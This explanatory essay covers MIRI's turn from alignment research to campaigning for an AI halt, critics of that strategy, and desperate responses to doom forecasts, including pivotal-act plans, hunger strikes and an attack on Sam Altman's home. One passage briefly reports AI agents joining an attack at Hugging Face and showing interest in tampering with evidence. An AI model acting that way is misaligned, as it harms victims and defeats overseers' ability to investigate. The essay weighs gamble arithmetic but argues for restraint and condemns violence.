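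If governments would not yet agree to a halt, MIRI proposed that they at least build an "off switch", meaning the laws, chip controls and procedures needed to shut down dangerous projects quickly if they later decided to. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), from MIRI's technical governance team, compared this path with three others: a national project to gain control of AI worldwide, light regulation like today's, and countries sabotaging one another's AI projects. The team thought all three carried an unacceptable risk of catastrophe.

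### The book and the campaign

By the end of 2024, MIRI was expressing its loss of hope in research more strongly. It said that alignment work, including its own, had gone "far too slowly to prevent disaster", and that extinction was extremely likely unless governments acted together to suspend the most advanced AI research. In 2025 its communications team concentrated on one project, Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which came out on 16 September.

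*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like present methods, everyone on Earth will die. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares wrote it to rally decision-makers and ordinary people. They called the situation "not hopeless" because superintelligence did not exist yet and people could still prevent it. They placed that hope in policy and had almost none that alignment could be solved in the time available.

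MIRI had wondered whether donors who had funded its mathematical research would also fund its campaign for a halt. In December 2025 it held its first fundraiser in six years and raised $3.4 million of its $6 million target. About 350 people gave, 195 of them new donors, according to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026). An anonymous donor then gave $2.9 million, and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz gave $10 million. Together these gifts roughly tripled MIRI's reserves. MIRI spent about $7.1 million in 2025 and expected to spend around $8 million in 2026.

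Much of the growth was in communications, where the team expanded from 5 people to 13, according to a March newsletter from MIRI (2026). The staff now publish a daily AI news service (MIRI, *Announcing: AI StopWatch*, 2026). The service also covers jobs, privacy and low-quality AI content, because the staff hope that people who come for those subjects will stay to read about extinction. The governance team drafted a sample treaty and studied how inspectors could track AI chips and check that nobody was using them for large training runs.

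In November 2026 MIRI launched a public campaign called *Do not accept*, presented as terms and conditions that AI companies have supposedly imposed on everyone. MIRI planned to show the campaign's film in cinemas and advertise outdoors in New York.

The tone had changed a good deal since 2022. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) marked the book's first anniversary by giving away a thousand copies "in celebration of still being alive and fighting".

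### Other groups seeking a ban

David Krueger, a machine-learning professor at the University of Montreal who has worked on alignment, founded Evitable, a nonprofit that aims to organise the public against the race to superintelligence. He had co-written a 2025 paper on "gradual disempowerment", which argued that people could lose control of their future even without a sudden AI takeover, as AI replaces them in the economy, culture and government. Someone who accepts this argument has a reason to support a halt even if they are fairly hopeful about alignment, because aligning individual systems might not prevent this loss of control.

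Andrea Miotti founded ControlAI after working on policy at Conjecture, the alignment company run by Connor Leahy. ControlAI's *Superintelligent AI* calls for a ban on developing superintelligence and asks the public to act. By December 2025, scores of British parliamentarians had backed its call to regulate the most powerful systems.

Other leaders in the field have moved somewhat in the same direction. Respondents to the February 2026 summit survey named advocacy and policy among the areas that most deserved extra investment, although a typical respondent considered doom much less likely than MIRI does. Support for advocacy is therefore not limited to people who have lost hope in research.

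### Whether blunt claims cost credibility

Several people advised MIRI to sound more moderate and save its credibility for achievable reforms. One supporter of the new strategy thought the TIME article's tone was unprofessional. MIRI rejected the advice in its 2024 communications plan, arguing that other groups were already making compromises, often while agreeing with MIRI in private, and that audiences were tired of being manipulated. Its main reason was that politicians would pass strong enough laws only if they understood that misaligned superintelligence would kill everyone, including their own children. It accepted that some people would stop inviting it to meetings.

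This reply follows from MIRI's estimate of the danger. If a full halt is the only way to prevent extinction, a weaker law won by careful diplomacy is worth little. For someone who puts the chance of doom at 20%, the weaker law may be worth having, and a campaign that makes politicians dismiss the subject could do harm.

Other critics think the claims themselves are wrong. One commenter on the plan put the chance of doom this century below 20% and found it premature to shut down a whole field because of informal arguments that produced no testable predictions about the years before the catastrophe. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) made a similar complaint about the book. They run Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work with AI, so they have a financial interest in rejecting a halt. Clara Collier, who has no such stake, objected in the magazine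 *Asterisk* that the book's authors had reached the same conclusions about modern AI as about the very different systems they imagined in 2008.

A MIRI employee answered that endpoints can be easier to foresee than the path to them. For example, anyone can predict that the chess program Stockfish will beat them, even though nobody can predict its moves. A critic of this kind of argument had already argued that a good theory of doom should imply something about the years in between, just as an astronomer who expects an asteroid to hit the Earth can also say where it will appear before impact.

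The employee said it had done so, because AI systems had begun to deceive people and hack, as MIRI had expected. The case became stronger in 2026, when about 700 of OpenAI's AI agents joined the attack at Hugging Face and one in five showed an interest in tampering with evidence. But such incidents also fit Christiano's less pessimistic view, so they do little to justify a doom estimate above 95%.

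### The effect on technical research

One commenter predicted that MIRI would gain little political influence but would succeed in "dissuading people from doing technical research". MIRI's agent foundations team did leave in 2024. Someone who helped the researchers set up independently wrote, in reply to MIRI's June 2024 newsletter, that he had at first thought the split was a very bad move. After talking to the team, he decided they would be better off raising their own money and setting their own agenda than staying in an organisation that "was not hopeful about their work".

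In this case MIRI's pessimism pushed out people who still believed in the research, but it may not have ended the research. Nobody has measured how many others it deterred from starting. Another commenter worried that MIRI was too sure of its framing of the problem. Few people had ever tried to solve alignment, and most of them thought about it in similar ways, so their failure was weak evidence of what a newcomer with different ideas might achieve.

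MIRI still does a small amount of alignment research, but Bourgon argued that only policy could give such work enough time to succeed. His announcement also included a dissent from a colleague, who thought research was MIRI's greater strength in the medium and long term. The colleague wanted MIRI to do technical work that regulators could use, such as safety standards, and expected more from persuading scientific advisers and company leaders than from campaigns aimed at the public.

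### Researchers as campaigners

Forum readers asked how the people MIRI had recruited to do mathematics would become effective lobbyists. MIRI admitted that it was fairly new to policy and was probably making mistakes. It hired writers and policy researchers, and looked for spokespeople other than Yudkowsky, whose time and stamina were limited. It decided not to organise protests, which it thought other groups did better, though staff could join as individuals. In March 2026 Soares was due to speak at a San Francisco march to ask the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI to promise to pause if every other major company did too.

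rcc (2026), in *rcc's Shortform*, criticized the November campaign's film for never defining superintelligence or explaining why it would kill anyone. Viewers would learn that extinction is bad, which they already believed, and would have to visit a website for the argument. Another reader thought the film was fine, because many people already distrust AI companies and have heard that AI might kill everyone. MIRI could test the film's effect by showing it to one group and not to another, then comparing their opinions. It had planned to hire someone in 2026 to measure which messages worked.

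### What MIRI has achieved

The book reached number seven on a New York Times bestseller list, and The New Yorker and The Guardian named it among the best books of 2025. Representative Brad Sherman held up a copy at a congressional hearing in January 2026 and referred to it when he announced that he was pushing for a law to keep AI controllable. Yudkowsky and Soares helped brief Senator Bernie Sanders, who held a public forum in April on the existential threat from AI.

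These are good measures of attention and access but much weaker evidence of an effect on policy. Members of Congress told MIRI that the book had influenced their thinking, though politicians often say such things to authors. No government has agreed to a halt, and Sanders said at his forum that the Senate had held "no serious discussion" of the threat.

Public debate changed faster later in the year. In an autumn update headed "Meeting the moment", MIRI wrote that a global conversation about AI had begun, and mentioned Coxon's resignation, calls for a slowdown from inside the industry and a series of incidents with rogue AI. MIRI had not directly caused any of these, but it may have made people more willing to take them seriously, since it had spent more than two decades spreading the arguments and three years presenting them to the public. Nobody has found a way to separate that influence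 from the effect of the incidents themselves.

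## Long-shot projects, desperate acts and the case for restraint

MIRI responded to its loss of hope by publishing a book and lobbying governments. Other people draw a more dangerous conclusion from the same forecast. They reason that humanity has little to lose if everyone is almost certain to die anyway, so a reckless plan with a small chance of working is better than a careful plan with no chance.

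### Why a pessimist might gamble

Simple arithmetic gives this argument some force. Let *p* be humanity's present chance of survival. Suppose a risky plan works with probability *q*, which raises the chance of survival to *s*, and otherwise destroys whatever chance there was. The plan makes survival more likely overall if:

*q* × *s* > *p*

If a risky plan would raise the chance of survival to 50% by succeeding and reduce it to zero by failing, someone who puts the chance at 1% without the plan should try it whenever it has more than a 2% chance of working. Someone who puts the chance at 30% should refuse unless the plan has more than a 60% chance of working. The two may agree on every detail of a plan with a 10% chance of success and still disagree about whether to try it.

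Measuring survival in log odds doesn't settle the matter. Compare a sure 1% chance of survival with a coin flip between 0.1% and 3%:

| Option | Chance of survival | Log odds (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| No gamble | 1% | −6.6 |
| Gamble, coin lands badly | 0.1% | −10.0 |
| Gamble, coin lands well | 3% | −5.0 |
| Gamble, average of the two scores | – | −7.5 |
| Gamble, score of the overall chance | 1.55% | −6.0 |

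Averaging the outcomes' scores in bits favours refusing the gamble, because falling from 1% to 0.1% loses 3.3 bits and rising to 3% gains only 1.6. The gamble looks worth taking if the overall chance of survival is calculated first and then converted to bits. This second method fits better with Yudkowsky's view that people should, in the long run, maximise the actual probability of survival. Anyone who thinks pessimists should refuse such gambles therefore needs reasons other than the average score in bits.

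One reason is that the argument counts only humanity's long-term survival. Even if AI were to kill everyone in ten years, an attack or a war would take those years from its victims.

The argument also takes the pessimist's forecast for granted. Suppose someone is 90% confident in a view that gives humanity a 1% chance, but thinks there is a 10% chance that the true figure is 80%. Their overall estimate is:

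0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 80% = 8.9%

If success would still raise the chance of survival to 50%, the plan now needs about an 18% chance of working to be worth trying, nine times as much as before. About 90% of the survival chance that a failed gamble would destroy comes from the possibility that the pessimist is wrong and humanity's chances are good.

### Arguments for restraint

The plan's chance of success is also a guess, and people tend to guess too high. Yudkowsky wrote in the April 2022 post that a clever scheme that seemed to him certain to work in theory might have a 50% chance in practice. Such errors are more dangerous when people are willing to act on a low chance of success. Few people can tell a 5% chance from a 0.5% one, but the decision depends on that difference for someone who will accept anything above 2%.

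The harder people search for a way out, the more they overestimate the plan they choose. Someone who considers fifty poor plans and picks the most promising will often pick the one they have overestimated most. Yudkowsky expected desperate people to do this and cling to a bad plan whose flaws they had failed to notice.

A failed plan can also ruin better ones. Yudkowsky thought desperate schemes were usually harmful, because they take resources from more realistic work and because their inventors dismiss criticism by saying that otherwise everyone is doomed. In the comments on *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, one reader agreed that people facing doom tend to turn to extreme strategies that use up trust and don't solve the problem. Another advised against being too clever and warned that a campaign of psychological warfare against OpenAI would backfire.

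A single reckless person can do this kind of harm. Ruby's warning about the unilateralist's curse applies here, and so does Joe Collman's point that huge damage is easier to plan than a solution. Suppose a post leads 99 readers to useful projects and one to a destructive plan. The post does harm overall if that plan does more than 99 times as much damage as an average project does good.

In his last argument, Yudkowsky asks why anyone would break their ethical rules when doing so won't save the world anyway, and says his own "aren't for sale at the price point of failure". His example is robbing a bank to give the money to the poor. Some people see at once that robbery erodes trust, discredits the cause and may end in arrest, and they count all of this among the consequences. He tells people who count only the money to stop calculating expected value and rely on their ordinary sense of right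 and wrong.

The argument that no extreme act would work is weaker than a rule against harming people, because it depends on a factual claim. Yudkowsky says he isn't promising to behave well, but he mostly expects to because he doesn't think there will be any worthwhile reason not to. A flat rule is safer for most people, since this argument won't stop a reader who believes they have found an exception, and desperate people are especially likely to believe that.

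In his TIME article, Yudkowsky asked governments to be willing to bomb a rogue data centre even at some risk of nuclear war. Readers on the Effective Altruism Forum disagreed about the proposal, much as the formula would predict. One thought it made sense for someone who put the chance of doom above 99% but was "absolutely insane" for someone who put it below 20%. Another thought it might be reasonable even at 10–20%.

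A third reader argued that people who know their estimate is an outlier should be cautious about acting drastically on it, even after lowering it to allow for other experts' views. This reader worried less about recommending drastic action to governments, because governments also hear from experts with more typical estimates, while an individual who acts alone avoids that check. A supporter of the TIME proposal made a similar distinction, writing that the possible need for a forcefully policed treaty did not excuse other ideas that merely sounded as extreme.

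Yudkowsky knew that plain talk of doom might drive some people to desperation, but thought no plans were left for them to disrupt. That view was easier to defend in 2022 than after MIRI had begun a public campaign that a violent act could discredit. An imagined questioner tells him that some of his self-proclaimed fans don't seem safe to be around. He replies that he failed to teach them what he knows, and that if he had foreseen this, he would have warned them not to try.

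### Enhancing human intelligence

Many long shots don't endanger anyone else's plans. One is human intelligence enhancement, which Yudkowsky and Soares hope people will pursue during a halt so that smarter people can solve alignment. In *FAQ* (August 2026), the LessWrong writer TsviBT argued for starting now. He regretted spending the previous decade on alignment, which he now considers far too hard to solve quickly.

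TsviBT favours reprogenetics, the use of genetic technology to influence which genes future children inherit. Researchers can already link many genes to intelligence by studying people alive today. He hopes parents will eventually be able to choose to have children with an average expected IQ of about 175, a level roughly one person in a million reaches now. He thinks such people might solve alignment or find a way to keep a ban in force.

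The obvious objection is that children take too long to grow up. A commenter on *New cause area*, an earlier post in favour of enhancement, pointed out that an enhanced child born today would need at least 20–25 years to become an active researcher. TsviBT agrees that reprogenetics is almost useless if AGI arrives within 15 years. His reply is that speeding it up still helps if AGI takes longer. Suppose each year carries a fixed chance *h* that AGI arrives and kills everyone, until enhanced people make the world safe. If extra work makes that happen in 40 years instead of 50, the chance of survival rises by:

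(1 − *h*)⁴⁰ − (1 − *h*)⁵⁰

| Yearly chance of AGI | Median wait for AGI | Gain in survival (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 13.5 years | 5.2 |
| 10% | 6.6 years | 1.0 |
| 20% | 3.1 years | 0.01 |
| 50% | 1 year | Practically zero |

TsviBT gave the 5% and 10% examples and called the 10% one extremely aggressive. But the AI Futures Project's November forecast is closer to the bottom of the table, where the benefit disappears. The calculation also optimistically assumes that enhanced people would certainly succeed and that the extra work would save a full ten years.

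Uncertainty about timelines helps TsviBT's case. Suppose someone thinks there is a 90% chance that the yearly figure is 50%, and a 10% chance that it is only 3%. The gain is then about 0.8 percentage points, nearly all from the slower possibility. So TsviBT only needs to show that there is a reasonable chance AGI is far away. A LessWrong moderator with shorter timelines found his argument basically correct and promoted the post.

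His reasons for expecting a longer wait look weaker than they did in August. He argued that AI systems get most of their abilities by copying human work and are still poor at forming new concepts. But AI's mathematical results since then are hard to explain as copying.

Enhancing adults' intelligence would avoid the wait for children to grow up, and TsviBT said he would probably join a Manhattan Project-scale effort to do it. But he knows of no method likely to make adults much smarter. Each experiment might take months or years and produce little data, so he expects the research to take decades. One reader preferred adult methods anyway, because adults can consent and researchers can see the results sooner.

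Other readers worried about the technology itself. One argued that early eugenicists had also promised too much and appealed to people's prejudices, and that genes with small separate effects may interact badly when combined. TsviBT answered that eugenics tried to impose one view of good and bad traits, while he wants parents to choose for themselves. He also wants independent scientists to check what companies tell parents. He set aside the possibility that enhancement would increase the danger from AI, since some of the cleverer people might choose to build it.

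The formula for desperate gambles doesn't apply to reprogenetics, because if the project fails, it will have used money and talent but left humanity's other chances of survival mostly intact. People who expect failure can therefore support some long shots without accepting that they have nothing to lose. They only need to ask whether the same effort would do more good elsewhere. TsviBT answers that enhancement is badly neglected, and he asked whether readers would rather be the 3,000th person working on AI safety or the third working on enhancement.

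### One decisive act

Yudkowsky's "pivotal act" is much closer to a desperate gamble. In it, whoever first has AGI uses it to stop everyone else from building it. The AI safety researcher Andrew Critch criticised the idea in *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022), less than three weeks after the "death with dignity" post. Critch had heard dozens of people argue, some jokingly but at least a dozen seriously, that the first company with safe AGI should forcibly shut down its rivals.

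These people reasoned that AGI could kill everyone, and that if a careful company let other projects continue, one of them would eventually build a dangerous system. They concluded that the careful company should use its AGI to destroy the others' hardware. Critch accepted both premises, except that in his version the whole world would be letting the other projects continue. He rejected the conclusion because the company would not have to act alone. Well before it had AGI, it could show influential outsiders what its systems could do, and those outsiders could help bring in regulation.

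His main objection was that the intention does harm long before anyone acts on it. A company planning such an act would have to hire people willing to treat the rest of the world as an enemy. Other organisations would stop trusting it, and its own staff might stop trusting one another. Departing employees would spread word of the plan, so rivals would fear an attack and hurry to build AGI first. If the company did get a powerful system, its staff would feel pressure to use it before anyone could stop them.

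Critch thought humanity should have some way to shut down out-of-control AI in an emergency. But he objected to AI companies planning it, and was relieved that OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic did not seem to favour the idea.

Several readers thought Critch had misread the disagreement. One replied that people favour a pivotal act because they have much less hope of persuading governments, not because they wrongly assume that a company must do everything itself. This reader added that "humanity should do X" is not a plan. Another said Critch had not shown that a pivotal act would be harder than getting all the major governments to cooperate. Critch answered, in the comments on *“Pivotal Act” Intentions*, that this comparison again left out the fear and panic that a plan for a pivotal act would cause beforehand.

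In June 2022 Critch proposed an alternative in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*. Many states and companies could each take on part of the work, for example by making the internet far more secure and installing devices that could disable equipment running rogue AI. He thought this would be safer because no single organisation would be trying to change the whole world at once.

Yudkowsky asked who would monitor every computer, and what would happen to countries that refused. He said he had talked about burning all GPUs to be frank about how frightening such measures are, and that a vague plan only sounds gentler. This is a fair reply, since any system that reliably stops everyone from building AGI will involve some coercion. But it matters who does the coercing, because governments acting openly under a treaty would frighten rival companies less than a competitor with a secret plan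 would.

Critch expected alarming evidence to build support for regulation, which seems partly right given the employees' letter after the Hugging Face break-in. But no government has agreed to a halt, so the pessimists' doubts about cooperation also remain reasonable.

### Hunger strikes and civil disobedience

In 2025 Guido Reichstadter staged a hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters in San Francisco, and two other protesters held one outside Google DeepMind's offices in London. A hunger strike risks only the striker's health and happens in public, so it doesn't cause the secret fear that worried Critch. Like Jacob Coxon's decision to give up his Anthropic shares, it is good evidence of sincerity.

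Reichstadter was an activist, not a safety researcher. According to Goldman's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026), he helped found Stop AI in 2024, a group that protests at AI companies' offices. He and another co-founder had previously been involved in PauseAI, a movement that campaigns to halt development of the most advanced AI. Holly Elmore, who leads the movement's separate American organisation, said she expelled them because they wanted to break the law as civil disobedience.

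In December 2025 Reichstadter went to jail for allegedly defying a judge's order to stay away from OpenAI's premises. Fear of extinction can't fully explain his tactics, because he had a long history of such protests on other subjects. In 2022 he climbed a bridge in Washington to protest the Supreme Court's abortion ruling.

### Violence and how safety groups responded

In November 2025 OpenAI told employees at its headquarters to shelter in place after callers told police that Reichstadter's co-founder was threatening to murder people at its offices. Goldman reports that the co-founder had disappeared after allegedly assaulting one of Stop AI's leaders during a dispute in which he reportedly suggested abandoning nonviolence. He was still missing in April 2026. *OpenAI locks down San Francisco offices* includes statements from activists. Those who had gone to his home and found it empty said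 they had warned security staff at the major AI companies, and urged him to let them know he was safe. PauseAI US condemned violence and threats of violence.

On 10 April 2026 somebody threw an incendiary device at Sam Altman's home in San Francisco. It set fire to an outside gate but injured nobody. Police arrested a 20-year-old man from Texas, who had allegedly gone on to OpenAI's headquarters and threatened to burn it down and kill anyone inside. According to court documents, he was carrying a text about the danger of AI and "our impending extinction" (Lozano and Oyekanmi, 2026, *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman*).

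Prosecutors charged him with attempted murder and other offences, and he pleaded not guilty. His lawyer told journalists in July that he had been suffering from acute psychosis at the time and was now receiving treatment, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026).

The suspect's known links to AI safety were through online forums. PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) says he joined its public chat server about two years before the attack and posted 34 messages. None explicitly called for violence, though moderators warned him about an ambiguous one. He had no role in the group and attended none of its events. Stop AI said he had asked on its forum whether speaking about violence would get him banned, and had stopped posting when told it would.

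Both groups condemned the attack, as did Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute. PauseAI banned the suspect from its server. A moderator began deleting his messages, as the group normally does after a ban, but stopped when staff realised that investigators might need them.

People disagree about whether talk of doom was partly to blame. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who writes a newsletter critical of AI alarm, told Goldman that nobody should be surprised by extreme acts when Yudkowsky and others insist that extinction is imminent. She thought such talk could radicalise anxious young people even without a call for violence. Mauro Lubrano of the University of Bath, who studies anti-technology extremism, warned against confusing people who want regulation or a pause with those who want to destroy technology by force. He thought it would be wrong to blame violence on the mere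 existence of protest groups, and that ignoring their concerns could make extreme behaviour more likely.

The document police found somewhat supports Weiss-Blatt's argument, since it suggests the suspect shared the forecast. But if his lawyer is right that he was seriously ill, a frightening idea from somewhere else might have affected him in the same way. One case can't show whether he would have attacked anyone if he had never heard of AI doom.

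PauseAI argues that without organised, peaceful movements, frightened people would act alone, with nobody urging restraint. The experiments on frightening messages give this some support. Yet the suspect had access to such a movement for two years and took part in none of its campaigns. Stop AI's firm answer may have kept talk of violence off its forum, but it also ended his contact there with people who might have argued him out of violence.

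The attack was also a small example of how a desperate act can interfere with a better plan. Elmore was flying to Washington for a peaceful demonstration and meetings with members of Congress when it happened. After landing, she faced questions about a man she had no reason to think was very involved with her group.

### How common each kind of conduct is

Neither of the two people in these news reports who made threats or faced charges over an attack was working as an AI safety researcher. One had helped found a protest group, and the other had only posted on forums. Hindustan Times' *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives* (2026) reported in July that violent threats against AI companies were rising, but some of the anger behind them probably has nothing to do with fear of extinction. Lubrano points out that people also fear AI's use in war, surveillance and the workplace.

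The hunger strikes involved three people. The dozen supporters of forcible shutdowns Critch mentioned would be about 1% of the 1,100 full-time workers at AI safety organisations in 2025, but he met them in 2022, when the field was smaller, and didn't say how many were researchers. There is no report that any of them tried to carry out such a plan. Enhancement is also a minority interest, though TsviBT's comparison between the 3,000th person and the third was illustrative, not an actual count.

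The most common gamble linked to high doom estimates is probably the lawful one of taking a job at an AI company in the hope of making the technology safer, as Joe Carlsmith did. Far more people in the field have done this than have joined a hunger strike, and critics of the companies would say it does more harm.

The lack of known violence by researchers is reassuring, but the field is too small for this to show that the risk is negligible. If none of 1,100 people commits a violent act in a year, the true yearly rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, by a standard statistical rule of thumb. Warnings about extinction also reach many more people than work in the field, and safety organisations cannot screen or supervise most of them.
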